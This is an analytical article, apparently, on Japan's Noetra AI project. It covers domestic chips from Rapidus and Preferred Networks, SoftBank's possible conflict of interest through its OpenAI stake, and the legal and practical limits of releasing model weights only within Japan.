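Preferred Networks designs its own AI chips, called MN-Core. In January 2025 it agreed to work on domestic AI computing with the cloud company Sakura internet and with Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker in Hokkaido. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and MUFG Bank own shares in both Rapidus and Noetra. In July 2025 Rapidus made its first working test transistors with 2-nanometre technology, which is among the most advanced in the industry. At the time, it planned to start mass production in 2027.

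Production volume may not be the main obstacle. If a Japanese chip reached a quarter of a Rubin GPU's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, matching Noetra's centre would take 110,000 such chips. Rapidus would have to process about 3,700 wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes chips, if each yielded 30 working chips. A plant that handles a few thousand wafers a month could do that in a month or two.

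A new chip usually takes two or three years to go from design to volume production, so a chip meant to train a model in 2030 would need a nearly finished design by early 2028. It would also need fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea, and software that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's customers have spent years finding faults in its software, but Noetra's engineers would have to find the faults in the new chip's software themselves, during the same two years in which they are supposed to build a world model.

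Running finished models is a more realistic use for Japanese chips before 2031 than training them. Preferred Networks is designing its next chip, the MN-Core L1000, for this purpose and plans to stack memory directly on the processor so that it can read weights faster. Memory speed currently holds back large models on robots' computers. If the chip works well, factories could use it in their local servers, even if Noetra still trained the model on Nvidia chips.

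Rapidus would still be exposed to American restrictions, because its manufacturing process comes from IBM and it uses American and Dutch equipment. A US government willing to stop Nvidia's exports to Japan could also stop spare parts for the factory, or claim authority over its chips on the grounds that they were made with American technology. Rapidus offers more protection against a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off Nvidia's own chip supply.

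### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank leads a project to make Japan less dependent on American AI, while its parent, SoftBank Group, is one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI. In February 2026 the group agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in instalments ending in October. By the group's own figures, this would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. That total is about ten times FRONTia's maximum cost under the original budget.

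SoftBank, the telecoms subsidiary, is also directly involved. It and SoftBank Group together own half of SB OAI Japan, which sells OpenAI's business tools to Japanese companies, and OpenAI owns the other half. SoftBank sells domestic AI as well. 林 (2026) reported in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも* that its subsidiary SB Intuitions began a free trial service for its Sarashina models on 13 October.

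SoftBank appears to have a financial conflict of interest. Noetra's 44 investors reportedly paid about ¥1 billion in total. If SoftBank paid a quarter of that, its share cost around $1.6 million, and its parent, SoftBank Group, has committed about 40,000 times as much to OpenAI. SoftBank Group would probably earn more if a Japanese manufacturer chose an OpenAI agent over one based on Noetra's model.

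SoftBank can also influence the outcome by deciding which engineers to lend, how much to charge for computing, and who gets chips first when they are scarce. If agents developed with OpenAI also run at Sakai, they could compete with Noetra for power and space.

SoftBank Group's move into robots could worry the other investors even more. In October 2025 it agreed to buy Swiss company ABB's robot business for $5.4 billion. ABB competes with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, the three companies whose recordings Noetra most needs. Those companies will want to know whether an engineer on loan from SoftBank can open the recordings.

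The companies don't appear to have answered the charge directly, but one can easily piece together a defence. theCUBE Research points out that Noetra isn't trying to outdo OpenAI's general models. The Next Web reports that Hironobu Tamba has left SoftBank. SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, presented the company's role as providing infrastructure so that Japanese industry can use its data safely in Japan. SoftBank could add that telecoms operators routinely sell competing products, and that customers with secret data need something different from customers who want the strongest chatbot.

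The defence is stronger for robots than for Noetra's first product. In the joint statement that Honda published, the companies describe their first model as the core of "AI agents and natural language processing", which is what OpenAI sells. OpenAI's models can already control robots to some extent, though slowly and at high cost, so the two businesses may overlap more over time.

SoftBank also has a strong reason to keep the project alive, since it could earn billions of yen a year from renting space or chips to Noetra, far more than it probably paid for its shares. That income gives it a weaker reason to make the model better than OpenAI's. None of this shows that SoftBank has held Noetra back. NEDO could reduce the suspicion by publishing what SoftBank charges, and Noetra could reduce it by keeping engineers from SoftBank away from other robot makers' recordings.

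### Open, but within Japan

Nvidia's announcement describes Noetra's future models as "open" but promises the weights to "domestic model developers and enterprises". NEDO describes a release inside Japan under a system that is meant to ensure transparency and serve the public interest. The two descriptions are consistent only if "open" means open to Japanese users, whereas anyone in the world can download Nvidia's own open models, such as Nemotron and Cosmos.

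The legal basis for the limit is unclear. 蕃新聞 and the Chinese site ifeng, which cites Nikkei, report that Noetra will offer its models widely to Japanese companies while following the amended Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. But Japan's Ministry of Finance says the amendment that parliament passed on 29 May 2026 concerns the screening of foreign investment in Japan. In March, the lawyers 松本, 武士俣 and 伊原 (2026) wrote that most of the bill's provisions would take effect within a year of its promulgation. It was promulgated on 5 June. Noetra's first weights are due by the end of March 2027, so they could come out before the new provisions apply.

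The reports may mean the Act as a whole. It has long included a separate permit system for transferring sensitive technology, which the trade-control association CISTEC explains in *超訳 外為法* (2025). The permits mainly cover technology for weapons and for listed goods such as advanced machine tools, along with anything a buyer might use for weapons. A general AI model doesn't obviously need a permit, though one that can control a precision machine tool might. Noetra could also use the investment rules to decide which companies in Japan count as foreign-controlled, but it hasn't said so.

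If the permit system applies, a German robot maker's subsidiary in Osaka could probably use the weights there but might need a permit to send them to its parent. Technology that a developer makes available to everyone is generally exempt. A worldwide release could therefore require less paperwork than one limited to Japan.

The limit will also be hard to enforce. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and METI wants thousands of engineers to have it. Once somebody posts a copy abroad, Noetra can't get it back. This hardly matters for the first model, because foreign developers can already download better ones for free. It would matter if a later model contained skills from Japanese factories that no free model had.

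Robot exports will test the rule before leaks do. The government wants Japanese companies to win more than 30% of the world market, so a robot maker that builds on Noetra's model will have to ship a version of the weights inside every robot it sells abroad. It can encrypt the weights, but the robot must be able to decrypt them to move, and a competitor that buys the robot has unlimited time to try to extract them. NEDO will have to let the weights leave Japan in some form, or Japanese robot makers will have to use a foreign model in the machines they export.
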